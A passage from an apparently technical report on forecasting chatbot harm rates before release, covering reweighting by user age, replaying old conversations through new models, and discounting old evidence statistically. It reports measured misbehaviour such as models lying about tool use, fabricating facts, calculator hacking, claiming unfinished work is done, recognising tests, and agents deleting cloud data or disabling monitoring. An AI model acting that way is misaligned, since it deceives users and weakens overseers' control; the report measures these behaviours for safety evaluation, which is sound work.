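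For reweighting, labelling adults as teenagers can matter more than labelling teenagers as adults. Suppose the figures in the running example are for users' true ages, and the developer knows that half of the new turns will come from teenagers but has only predicted ages for the old turns. If its system labels 12% of the old teenage turns as adult, the estimate rises only from 46.7 to 47.1. If it instead labels 5% of the old adult turns as teenage, the estimate falls to 36. There were nine times as many adult turns, so 5% of them is 13,500, nearly half the number of real teenage turns. Including them lowers the apparent teenage rate from 80 to 59 (own arithmetic, assuming that mislabelled turns are as risky as others from the same age group).

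The 5% figure is invented, but this kind of error does happen. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were given the teenage version. This is partly deliberate, since OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age. That is a reasonable way to protect teenagers, but it makes the label a less accurate measure of who is a teenager.

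The label also affects which product a person gets. A teenager mislabelled as an adult gets the adult version, so the harm rate among accounts labelled as teenage leaves out the teenagers with the least protection. Ideally, the developer would estimate separate harm rates for correctly labelled teenagers, teenagers labelled as adults, correctly labelled adults and adults labelled as teenagers.

To do that, it would need the true ages of a random sample of users. OpenAI's existing age checks don't provide such a sample, because their main purpose is to let adults leave the teenage version. An outside company, Persona, checks a selfie or an identity document and deletes it within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. A developer could invite randomly chosen users to verify their age in the same way, although those who accepted might differ from those who refused.

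Other important characteristics, such as health, debt and isolation, are more private than age, and few users would want a chatbot company to keep records of them. Keeping only totals would partly solve this problem. Standardisation needs only the number of turns and harmful replies in each group, and the group's expected share in the new system. A developer could therefore calculate the totals and delete the individual labels, if it had decided in advance which groups to count.

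Another approach is to reweight by what people ask about instead of who they are. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) treats covariate shift this way, measuring how the prompts a model receives after release differ from those used to fine-tune it. Some evidence suggests that content can matter more than personal characteristics. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used a dataset of safety ratings called DICES to simulate changes in both the conversations and the people rating them, and found that the change in conversations mattered more. This result is only suggestive, because the people in that study were raters, not users. Reweighting by topic would miss cases in which a teenager and an adult ask the same question and only the teenager is at risk.

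Some conversations, such as the temporary chats that Williams and colleagues excluded, are missing from the record. If teenagers prefer temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, the recorded teenage rate will be too low, and giving the recorded turns more weight will not correct it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) addresses this combination of a changed population and outcomes observed for only some cases. In partly simulated tests on intensive-care data, its method estimated the target population's true risk more accurately than methods that address one problem at a time. The paper suggests extending the approach to language models. Until someone does, a developer could ask a sample of users for permission to grade their temporary chats and compare the harm rate with that of recorded chats.

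## What is learned by replaying old conversations through the new model?

Reweighting can't correct for a change of model, because the old model wrote every reply in the old record. *Replay* avoids this problem by taking conversations from the old deployment, replacing the old model's reply with one from the new model, and grading the new reply. OpenAI, which calls the method *deployment simulation*, has published most of the evidence on how well it works.

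In the running example, the developer could replay all 300,000 old turns through the new model. Suppose, using invented figures, that the new model gives 27 harmful replies to adults and 36 to teenagers, where the old chatbot gave 36 and 24. The overall rate would rise only from 20 to 21 per 100,000, but the adult rate would fall to 10 and the teenage rate would rise to 120. The forecast for a product with half its turns from teenagers would then be 65 per 100,000 (own arithmetic). Replay provides the new model's rate in each group, and reweighting adjusts for the new mix of users, so it makes sense to use both.

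### OpenAI's five steps

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which is called the *prefix*, and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
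4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each, and measures how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether its list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close the forecasts were.

The last step is the most valuable because it can show the developer that its forecasts were wrong. But it can't reveal errors in the graders. If a grader misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. The accuracy results below therefore show how well replay predicts the graders' labels, which may differ from the actual harm.

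The new model writes only one reply per prefix. Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the results, but not made entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the figures for the methods replay was compared with. Both corrections made replay look worse, which is some reassurance about the team's honesty.

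One competing method was *Challenging Prompts*, the set of difficult prompts from real use that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The other was the *previous-rate baseline*, which assumes that each harm rate will be the same as the last model's.

Replay predicted the direction of most large changes correctly. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%). However, three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to any of the prompts and the study counted the tie as an error. Without extremism, replay was right for nine of the ten remaining rates and Challenging Prompts for seven. With small changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release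 with blind forecasts, each method was right in seven of nine cases (own count).

Replay also estimated GPT-5.4's actual rates better than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories. The *p*-value was 0.047, but it had been 0.13 with the March forecasts and 0.006 with the April ones. Williams and colleagues say the final figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

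Across all three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000, and any method that separates common failures from rare ones will have a high correlation over so wide a range. For GPT-5.4 alone, I calculate a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

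### Why replay did not beat the previous model's rates

Williams and colleagues predicted that replay would beat the previous-rate baseline, but it did not. Replay was slightly worse on average, although it was better in 11 of the 20 categories. The *p*-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

The test scored each forecast by how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were correct. Misjudging a common failure costs more under this rule than misjudging a rare one by the same factor, so a few categories had a large influence on the result. The three that mattered most were:

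| Rate per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the jump in lying about tools almost exactly, which the old record could not have done. It lost that advantage on fabricated facts, where it predicted a large fall but the rate rose. By my own calculation, calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

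Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the overall result. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so the baseline, which assumes no change, was hard to beat. Their simulation also had a fixed bias, which matters most when the true rate has barely changed. Replay was closer to the true rate than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

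Developers learn which categories change a lot only after release, so they can't use that to decide where to use replay. Before release, they can see only where replay predicts a large change. On the published, rounded figures, the replay forecast differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them (own count), a much weaker result than 12 out of 13.

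Typical errors were also similar. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for replay across the releases. For GPT-5.4, the median was about 1.5 for both replay and the previous-rate baseline (own arithmetic), but the largest error was a factor of 21 for replay and about 5 for the baseline. I therefore think a developer should investigate when replay predicts a large change, and be especially reluctant to relax when it predicts a large improvement.

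### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation?

A replay forecast can be wrong because users have started having different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. Once the new model has real users, the developer can separate these errors by running another replay, this time using the new model's own conversations. The two errors multiply:

forecast from old conversations / observed rate = (forecast from old conversations / forecast from new conversations) × (forecast from new conversations / observed rate)

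Only the conversations change in the first factor on the right. The model and the conversations both stay the same in the second, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulation. The errors can also cancel. If the change in conversations doubles the forecast and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

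Calculator hacking shows how serious a simulation error can be. The forecast suggested that OpenAI had nearly eliminated the problem, but the real rate was about 21 times the forecast. If changes in the conversations contributed at most a factor of 2.5, the simulation must have made the forecast at least 8 times too low (own arithmetic). Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its web browser, so a replay with an unrealistic browser could plausibly miss it. But Williams and colleagues suspect that their simulation errors came mainly from generating the replies with different software from the one that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed.

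Preparing the data can introduce errors too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts that may be partly an artefact of removing identifying details from the conversations.

Much of the error came from the simulation, which is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But changes in the conversations could matter much more after a bigger change than a new model in the same series, such as the running example's rise from 10% to 50% in the share of turns from teenagers.

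### Comparing one replay with another

A developer can measure the simulation error before release by replaying the *old* model on its own conversations, where the true rate is known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this test for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but it could not explain several of the errors for misaligned behaviour.

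The same card compares the replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with the replay of GPT-5.5, not with GPT-5.5's real rates. If the simulation understates both models' rates by the same factor, the error cancels. In the running example, suppose the new model's replay gives 21 harmful replies per 100,000 and the old chatbot's replay gives 15, although its real rate was 20. The new model then gives harmful replies 1.4 times as often as the old one, whereas comparing its replay with the old chatbot's real rate would make the two look about the same. A better forecast for the old mix of users is 20 × 21/15 = 28 per 100,000 (own arithmetic). The correction fails if the simulation affects the two models differently, for example because the new one relies more on a tool that the simulation handles badly.

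For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% and disallowed mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%. It treated changes as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories. With ten categories and no real changes, this approach would produce up to about one false alarm on average (my arithmetic). The replay showed no calculator hacking. After the GPT-5.4 forecast, I would want that result confirmed in real use, even with the improved simulation.

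The absolute rates are harder to trust than the comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that about 56 in 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the gap between the two forecasts presumably comes from changes in how OpenAI ran the measurement.

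Those changes also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release. It says it will prioritize such checks in future. I think this matters a lot, because the main advantage of replay is that its forecasts can be checked. OpenAI could solve this by keeping a frozen copy of the old simulation and graders until the checks are done. No other developer seems to have published a test of replay on its own private traffic, so it is unclear how well these results would carry over to other companies.

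### Can the model tell that it is in a replay?

Replay has a clear advantage over conventional tests when it comes to *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. To measure this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade its work.

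| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Many of the conventional tests had a format that was easy to spot, such as exam-style questions. When the model took a real conversation for a test, it was often because the user was informally testing it or asking for help with schoolwork.

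The 26.8% figure for alignment tests is an average over 15 tests, and nearly all of it comes from one, in which the model has an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and the model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of those. In eight of the other tests, it never mentioned being tested. The classification results are much more consistent and are better evidence that replay looks like real use.

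The experiment leaves an important gap because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations, whereas in a real forecast a new model continues conversations in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies. A sufficiently capable model might detect that those replies don't sound like its own. Developers could check for this by repeating the experiment with each new model on its predecessor's conversations.

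### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs commands and uses online services. One session can include hundreds of these actions, and their results depend on files and services that may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past actions and their results, and read-only versions of online services. A GPT-5.4-based judge was then shown a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when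 the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, where chance would be 50%.

That success may need constant maintenance. In the same kind of test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated version won only 42% of the time. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which may have been better at spotting the simulation, so the simulation may not have got worse.

Real use also gave some support to the GPT-5.6 forecast. Replay suggested that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of Sol. This is good evidence that replay can work for agents, but some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol, which made forecasting easier than it would have been with only the predecessor's sessions.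 OpenAI also warns that its employees use Sol differently than its customers do.

### Using public conversations from other users

Researchers outside an AI company can't usually see its users' conversations, and a company launching its first chatbot has none of its own. Both could replay public conversations instead, most obviously those in WildChat, a dataset of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Replaying these chats effectively tests whether evidence transfers from one group of users to another, since the people who accepted that offer may differ a lot from today's ChatGPT users.

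Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the results predicted real ChatGPT rates better than I would have expected. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. If the true rate were 20 per 100,000, errors of that size would give estimates of about 8 or 49 with WildChat, and 11 or 35 with recent conversations (my arithmetic). WildChat was much weaker for comparing models, correctly predicting which of two would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

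*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. It found that WildChat could reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in real use, even though the people in the dataset had never used a model with this fault. A new failure can evidently appear in replies to old questions, as long as the questions give the model an opportunity.

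WildChat did much worse on six categories related to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors "about 37× larger" in these categories than in the others, but that number probably isn't a ratio of average error factors. An error factor can't be below 1, so a 37-fold ratio would put the average for these categories at 37 or more, yet the reported average for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, is only 3.6. Still, a separate score that allows for chance also showed significantly larger errors for these categories. A good explanation is that about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and few resemble the long tasks that people now give to agents.

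Outside researchers face a further difficulty because companies don't usually publish their models' private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, which is unsurprising because it is hard to detect without seeing the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. However, nobody has compared the WildChat results for the other companies' models with their real traffic, and the grader was an OpenAI model that might be biased towards other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the rankings could also agree because both methods mostly measure general quality instead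 of serious misalignment.

### What the old conversations leave out

Replay can't show how the new model treats people who never used the old one, such as children under 13 in the running example. Replaying more adult conversations wouldn't help, though public data might if it included enough children and identified them. Graders also see only the text of a replayed conversation, so they will miss advice that is dangerous only because of who is reading it.

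Replay is also poor at predicting how users will adapt. Suppose the old chatbot refused to discuss extreme diets, and teenagers who asked about them soon changed the subject. If the new model answers, some teenagers will ask for more detail, and the conversation could become much more dangerous. Replay would catch the first bad answer but none of the later ones, because the old record doesn't contain the follow-up questions. Simulating more turns didn't help in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, but I expect it to matter more when the new model behaves very differently from the old one.

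New tools cause a similar problem. People don't ask a chatbot to manage their email before it can, so old conversations may give the new model few reasons to use an email tool. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of accuracy after a sudden change in what a model can do. A developer adding a major tool should therefore first collect new conversations from a small group of users, then replay those as the model changes.

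Replay can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, so a developer needs other methods for harms that would be unacceptable even at that rate.

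## How much should old evidence be discounted when its bias is unknown?

Reweighting and replay make old evidence more representative of the target system, but some bias usually remains. A developer that knew the size and direction of this bias could subtract it. Developers usually know neither, so they must decide how much weight to give an estimate that is probably wrong by an unknown amount.

### The best weight for a biased estimate

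Suppose the developer has an old estimate with variance v₀ and bias b, and an independent, unbiased estimate from the pilot with variance v₁. It gives the old estimate a weight w and the new one the remaining 1 − w. The combination has a bias of wb, so its mean squared error is:

w² × (v₀ + b²) + (1 − w)² × v₁

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives w × (v₀ + b²) = (1 − w) × v₁. Solving for w:

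w = v₁ / (v₁ + v₀ + b²)

Since b is unknown, b² here stands for the average squared bias over all the sizes of bias that the developer considers plausible.

Even a badly biased record can be useful at the right weight. In the first section's invented example, the old record had a variance of 9 and a squared bias of 100, while the small new sample had a variance of 100 and no bias. The best weight on the old record is 100 / (100 + 9 + 100), or 0.48, which gives the combined estimate a mean squared error of 52, about half that of either source alone. If the developer weighted the two estimates only by their variances, the old record would get a weight of 0.92 and the error would be 92 (own arithmetic).

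If the old record grows without limit, its variance v₀ falls to zero but its bias remains. The best weight therefore rises only to 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5, and the error falls only from 52 to 50 (own arithmetic). However large it gets, a biased record is never more useful than an unbiased estimate with a variance of b².

### Discounting a count of events

The standard way to apply a discount in Bayesian statistics is the *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power prior distributions for regression models*, introduced. It raises the likelihood of the old data to the power a₀, the discount factor, before using it as part of the prior:

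prior for the new analysis ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a₀ × initial prior

The initial prior describes what the developer knew before it had any data. The old data count in full when a₀ = 1 and are ignored when a₀ = 0.

For rare events, raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1 is equivalent to multiplying the counts by that power. If the harm rate per turn is λ, the likelihood of 60 harmful replies in 300,000 turns is proportional to λ⁶⁰ × e^(−300,000λ). Raising it to the power 0.1 gives λ⁶ × e^(−30,000λ), which is the likelihood of 6 harmful replies in 30,000 turns. The estimated rate is still 20 per 100,000, but the 95% interval widens from 15–26 to about 7–44 (own arithmetic).

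The best value of a₀ follows from the formula for w. Harm rates tend to change by factors, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. A count of k events has a standard deviation of about √k, which is a relative error of 1/√k, so the logarithm of the rate has a variance of about 1/k. For the old chatbot, v₀ is 1/60, or 0.017. Discounting leaves 60a₀ events and so raises the variance to v₀/a₀. The formula for w treats the old estimate as if its variance were v₀ + b², and on the log scale the drift variance τ² takes the place of b². Setting v₀/a₀ equal to v₀ + τ² gives:

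a₀ = v₀ / (v₀ + τ²)

effective events = 60 × a₀ = 1 / (1/60 + τ²)

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, proved that for normally distributed data, the power prior with this value of a₀ gives the same answer as a model that treats the old and new studies as exchangeable draws from one population. (Their formula has 2τ² where this one has τ², because their τ² is the variance of each study around the population average, and the difference between two studies has twice that variance.) They consider it desirable that a₀ falls as the old dataset grows, because collecting more old data shouldn't be enough to make it dominate.

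This is a good reason to choose τ rather than a₀ directly. If a developer set a₀ to 0.1 and then graded ten times as many old conversations, its old record would count as 60 effective events instead of 6, even though the developer had learned nothing about the new model.

The preprint *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) defines the best a₀ as the one that gives the best predictions of the new data, scored by how much probability they assign to what actually happens. For a rare event whose rate changes moderately, the result reduces to the formula for effective events above, with the squared log change in place of τ² (own arithmetic). This agreement between two definitions of "best" is some reassurance that the limit on old data doesn't depend on the choice of definition.

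### Where can an estimate of drift come from?

The old chatbot's record covers only one model, so it can't show how much harm rates change between models. In *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, Röver and Friede (2026) similarly note that a single earlier medical trial contains no information about how much trials differ, so the analyst must get it from elsewhere.

One of their examples is a trial of the drug ramipril in children with Alport syndrome, a rare inherited kidney disease. Only 20 patients entered the randomised trial, but there were observational data on another 70. The statisticians assumed a moderately conservative amount of variation between studies. On that assumption, the 70 patients counted as about 26, and including them made the trial's interval a third narrower. The assumption mattered a great deal. Under the original assumption, the earlier data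 were compatible with a new hazard ratio up to 5.6 times the old estimate. Halving the assumed scale of variation lowered that limit to 3.1 times, and doubling the scale raised it to 24 times.

For chatbots, the best public source is the table of harm rates that Williams and colleagues published for four OpenAI models. The table contains 24 changes from one model to the next, excluding extremism, which had very few events. τ can be estimated as the root mean square of the logarithms of these changes, which is 0.55, equivalent to a factor of 1.7 (own arithmetic). This treats the average log change as zero, which is close to the actual average of 0.10.

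Some of this variation comes from sampling. Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three models and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4, so we can estimate the sampling variance of each change. Subtracting it lowers τ to about 0.48 (own arithmetic).

The table shows what the old chatbot's 60 harmful replies would be worth under these and other estimates, along with the ceiling, 1/τ², the worth of an infinitely large record (own arithmetic).

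| Source of the estimate | τ | Effective events from 60 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all nine content categories | 0.16 | 25 | 42 |
| Last two releases, without sampling noise | 0.33 | 8 | 9 |
| Last two releases | 0.41 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| All three releases, without sampling noise | 0.48 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| All three releases | 0.55 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

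Based on the estimates for all three releases, the old record provides only as much information as three or four events from the target system. At a harm rate of 20 per 100,000, the target system would produce 3.1 events in about 15,700 turns, so the pilot of 20,000 turns provides slightly more information than the old chatbot's 300,000. Using the old record alone, a 95% interval for the new model's rate would be about 7 to 60 per 100,000, even if the users stayed the same. With unlimited old data, it would still be about 7 to 59 (own arithmetic).

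The new users make little difference to this result. Reweighting for the larger share of teenagers reduced the record's precision from 60 events to about 32. After allowing for drift with τ = 0.55, the 32 events are equivalent to 3.0 events, and the original 60 would be equivalent to 3.1 (own arithmetic). When drift is this large, a developer can reweight heavily with little further loss, because drift would have removed most of that precision anyway.

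The first row of the table is more encouraging, because an old record can be fairly informative about the total. But a developer shouldn't use the value of τ for the total to support a claim about a single harm such as self-harm.

Records from older models are even weaker evidence. If each release changes harm rates independently, the drift variances add up, and after three releases τ should be 0.55 × √3, or 0.95. The actual changes between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 give 0.94. GPT-5's record therefore counts for at most about 1.1 events as evidence about GPT-5.4 (own arithmetic).

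If a developer replays old conversations through the new model, τ has to measure how far replay forecasts tend to miss, rather than how much models differ. For the same eight categories, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by 0.34 on this scale, compared with 0.40 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Over all three releases, however, replay missed by 0.59, slightly more than the 0.55 for reusing the old rates (own arithmetic). Sampling noise in the replays explains part of replay's error, and OpenAI has since improved its simulation. Until OpenAI publishes more checks against real use, there is little basis for giving a replayed record a much smaller discount.

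### How precise does the discount need to be?

A rough value of τ is usually good enough. Suppose the users have not changed and the pilot contains four harmful replies, so its log rate has a variance of 1/4. The table compares several ways of combining the pilot with the old record when the true τ is 0.55 (own arithmetic, on the log scale).

| Treatment of the old record | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
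| Best discount (a₀ = 0.05) | 0.14 |
| Half the best discount factor | 0.15 |
| Twice the best discount factor | 0.16 |
| Ignore it (a₀ = 0) | 0.25 |
| Pool it in full (a₀ = 1) | 0.28 |

A discount factor that is wrong by a factor of two does little harm, but pooling the old data in full is worse than discarding it. Reznik found the same pattern in exact calculations, with a larger gap. In one case, the probability of an event had changed from 30% to 50%, and the analyst had 1,000 old observations for predicting about 4,000 new ones. The best discount gave a penalty of 3.2, and full pooling gave 67.4. By this report's calculation, ignoring the old data would have given a penalty of about 3.9.

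Discounting the whole record also works better than using a small random part of it at full weight. A random sample containing three of the old chatbot's harmful replies would have a sampling variance of 1/3 on top of the drift. The discounted record has the same drift but a sampling variance of 1/60, so its total error is about half as large (own arithmetic). This comparison doesn't settle whether to drop the oldest weeks of a record, because those weeks may be more biased than recent ones.

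### Why one model family is a weak basis

The τ estimate of 0.55 uses 24 changes from only three releases. Whatever OpenAI changed in GPT-5.1 may have affected several categories at once, as the simultaneous rise in hate and harassment suggests. The first release gives a τ of 0.76 and the other two about 0.4 each. A 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.43 to 0.76 if all 24 changes were independent, but from about 0.3 to 2 if each release supplied only one independent observation. In the second case, the old record could be worth anything from nine events to a quarter of one (own arithmetic). The right interval is presumably somewhere between these two.

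The three releases were also all updates within one series. A new generation of models, or a product with a new tool, might change harm rates more. Rewriting only a few lines of a system prompt might change them less, but that isn't a safe assumption, because harm rates have swung widely within single deployments. The estimate of τ also depends heavily on leaving out extremism, whose three changes contribute more to the sum of squares than the other 24 together. Including them would raise τ to 0.85 (own arithmetic).

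The best remedy is for developers to keep and publish harm rates for every release, measured with the same graders. A company that releases a model every two months could have a dozen release-to-release changes in harm rate per category within about two years. A company without such a history could reasonably start from a τ of about 0.5, and should have a specific argument for anything much lower.

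### Asking experts about the bias

A developer also knows things about the new model that aren't in any table of past releases, such as what its training rewarded. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) presents a way to turn such knowledge into numbers.

Their example was a treatment that stops Rhesus-negative pregnant women from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. A British appraisal had found 11 relevant studies but based its main conclusions on the two it considered most relevant. Turner and colleagues wanted to use more of the evidence without pretending that it was all equally good. Their method has four steps:

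1. The analysts write down the exact question, including the population, the treatments and the outcome.
2. For each study, they describe an idealised version that asks the same question as the original but has no flaws in its execution.
3. Comparing the real study with the idealised one reveals *internal* biases, such as patients dropping out. Comparing the idealised study with the question reveals *external* biases, such as a different dose.
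4. Assessors go through a checklist, then each marks a range for the size of every bias.

The analysts then subtract the average expected bias from each study's result and add the uncertainty about the bias to the result's variance. In the example, this mainly increased the uncertainty, almost tripling the combined estimate's variance while moving the estimate about 10% further from "no effect".

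A later application, *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, describes the questioning in more detail. Four assessors, mostly statisticians, judged the internal biases, and four specialists in the treatment judged the external ones. They discussed each study together but marked their ranges independently. They aimed for ranges that were twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it.

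For a chatbot, the graders' errors and missing temporary chats would be internal biases, and the new model and new users would be external ones. Suppose the assessors expect the new model to multiply the harm rate by 0.8 to 2, and unrecorded differences between old and new users to multiply it by 0.8 to 1.25. On the log scale, the first range is centred on a factor of 1.26 with a standard deviation of 0.47, and the second is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.23. The variances sum to 0.27, so the combined standard deviation, τ, is 0.52. The forecast rises from the reweighted 46.7 per 100,000 to 59, and the reweighted record carries about as much information as 3.3 events (own arithmetic).

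Discounting an old estimate reduces its influence but leaves it centred on the old rate, so it can't produce the shift from 46.7 to 59. A developer with reason to expect the new model to be worse should shift the estimate as well as discount it.

The assessors may be wrong, and a developer's own staff may want to release the model. Splitting the work between people with different jobs helps a little. AI developers have an advantage over medical researchers because they can compare the assessors' ranges with measured harm rates a few weeks after release. After several releases, a developer would know whether the ranges contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time, as they should.

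### The discount at which the decision changes

When people disagree about τ, the developer can use a *tipping-point analysis* to calculate how much τ would have to change to reverse the decision.

Suppose, as before, that the developer won't release the chatbot if the estimated harm rate is above 60 per 100,000. After reweighting, the old record has the precision of about 32 harmful replies in 69,000 turns. Suppose also that the pilot contains 14 harmful replies in its 20,000 turns, a rate of 70. The combined estimate is then:

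(14 + 32a₀) / (20,000 + 69,000a₀)

Setting this equal to 60 per 100,000 gives a₀ = 0.21 (own arithmetic, ignoring the small effect of the initial prior).

| a₀ | Old record counts as | Combined estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 70 |
| 0.09 (from τ = 0.55) | 2.9 in 6,200 | 64 |
| 0.21 | 6.8 in 14,700 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 16 in 34,500 | 55 |
| 1 | 32 in 69,000 | 52 |

A discount factor of 0.21 is easier for most people to understand when translated back into drift. With 32 old events, it corresponds to a τ of 0.34, or typical changes in the harm rate by a factor of 1.4 from one model to the next (own arithmetic). The chatbot passes if harm rates usually change by less than that.

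The full set of OpenAI releases suggests a τ that would not support release, but the last two releases alone, with sampling noise removed, give a τ of 0.33, which would just tip the decision in favour of release. In a case this close, the developer should collect a larger pilot rather than argue about τ, since more of its own data would make the answer depend less on the discount. If the tipping point had been 0.9, the developer could safely refuse to release the chatbot without settling on an exact value for τ.

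Medical statisticians sometimes report results under a few fixed discounts instead. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials*, for example, repeated its simulations with the old data at full, half and no weight. Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, regard trying several settings as a normal part of responsible reporting. Reporting several discounts is better than reporting only one, but half weight is not a neutral middle, because it can imply a very stable series of models. For the old chatbot's 60 events, a₀ = 0.5 is right only if τ is 0.13, which means that harm rates typically change by no more than about 14% (own arithmetic).

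### Is a chosen discount arbitrary?

According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of the power prior is that a₀ is hard to choose. A sceptic could say that a developer who picks 0.05 might as easily have picked 0.5, and that using the old data in full or leaving them out entirely would be more objective.

Using the old data in full means setting a₀ = 1, and leaving them out means setting a₀ = 0. Neither is more objective than a value in between. Full pooling assumes that harm rates never change from one model to the next, a strong assumption that the developer doesn't have to write down and that OpenAI's figures contradict. Leaving the data out is correct only if the old rate gives no information about the new one, but in the same figures, common failures mostly stayed common.

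The objection is more serious when a developer chooses the discount after seeing the pilot, because it then has an incentive to pick a value that lets the model pass. In the example above, any value over 0.21 would let it pass. The developer can prevent this by recording τ and the reasons for it before anyone grades the pilot, and by publishing the tipping point along with the result. A regulator could also set a default, such as τ = 0.5, which developers could lower only by showing that their own past releases had changed less. Officials could check compliance almost as easily as they compare two benchmark scores.

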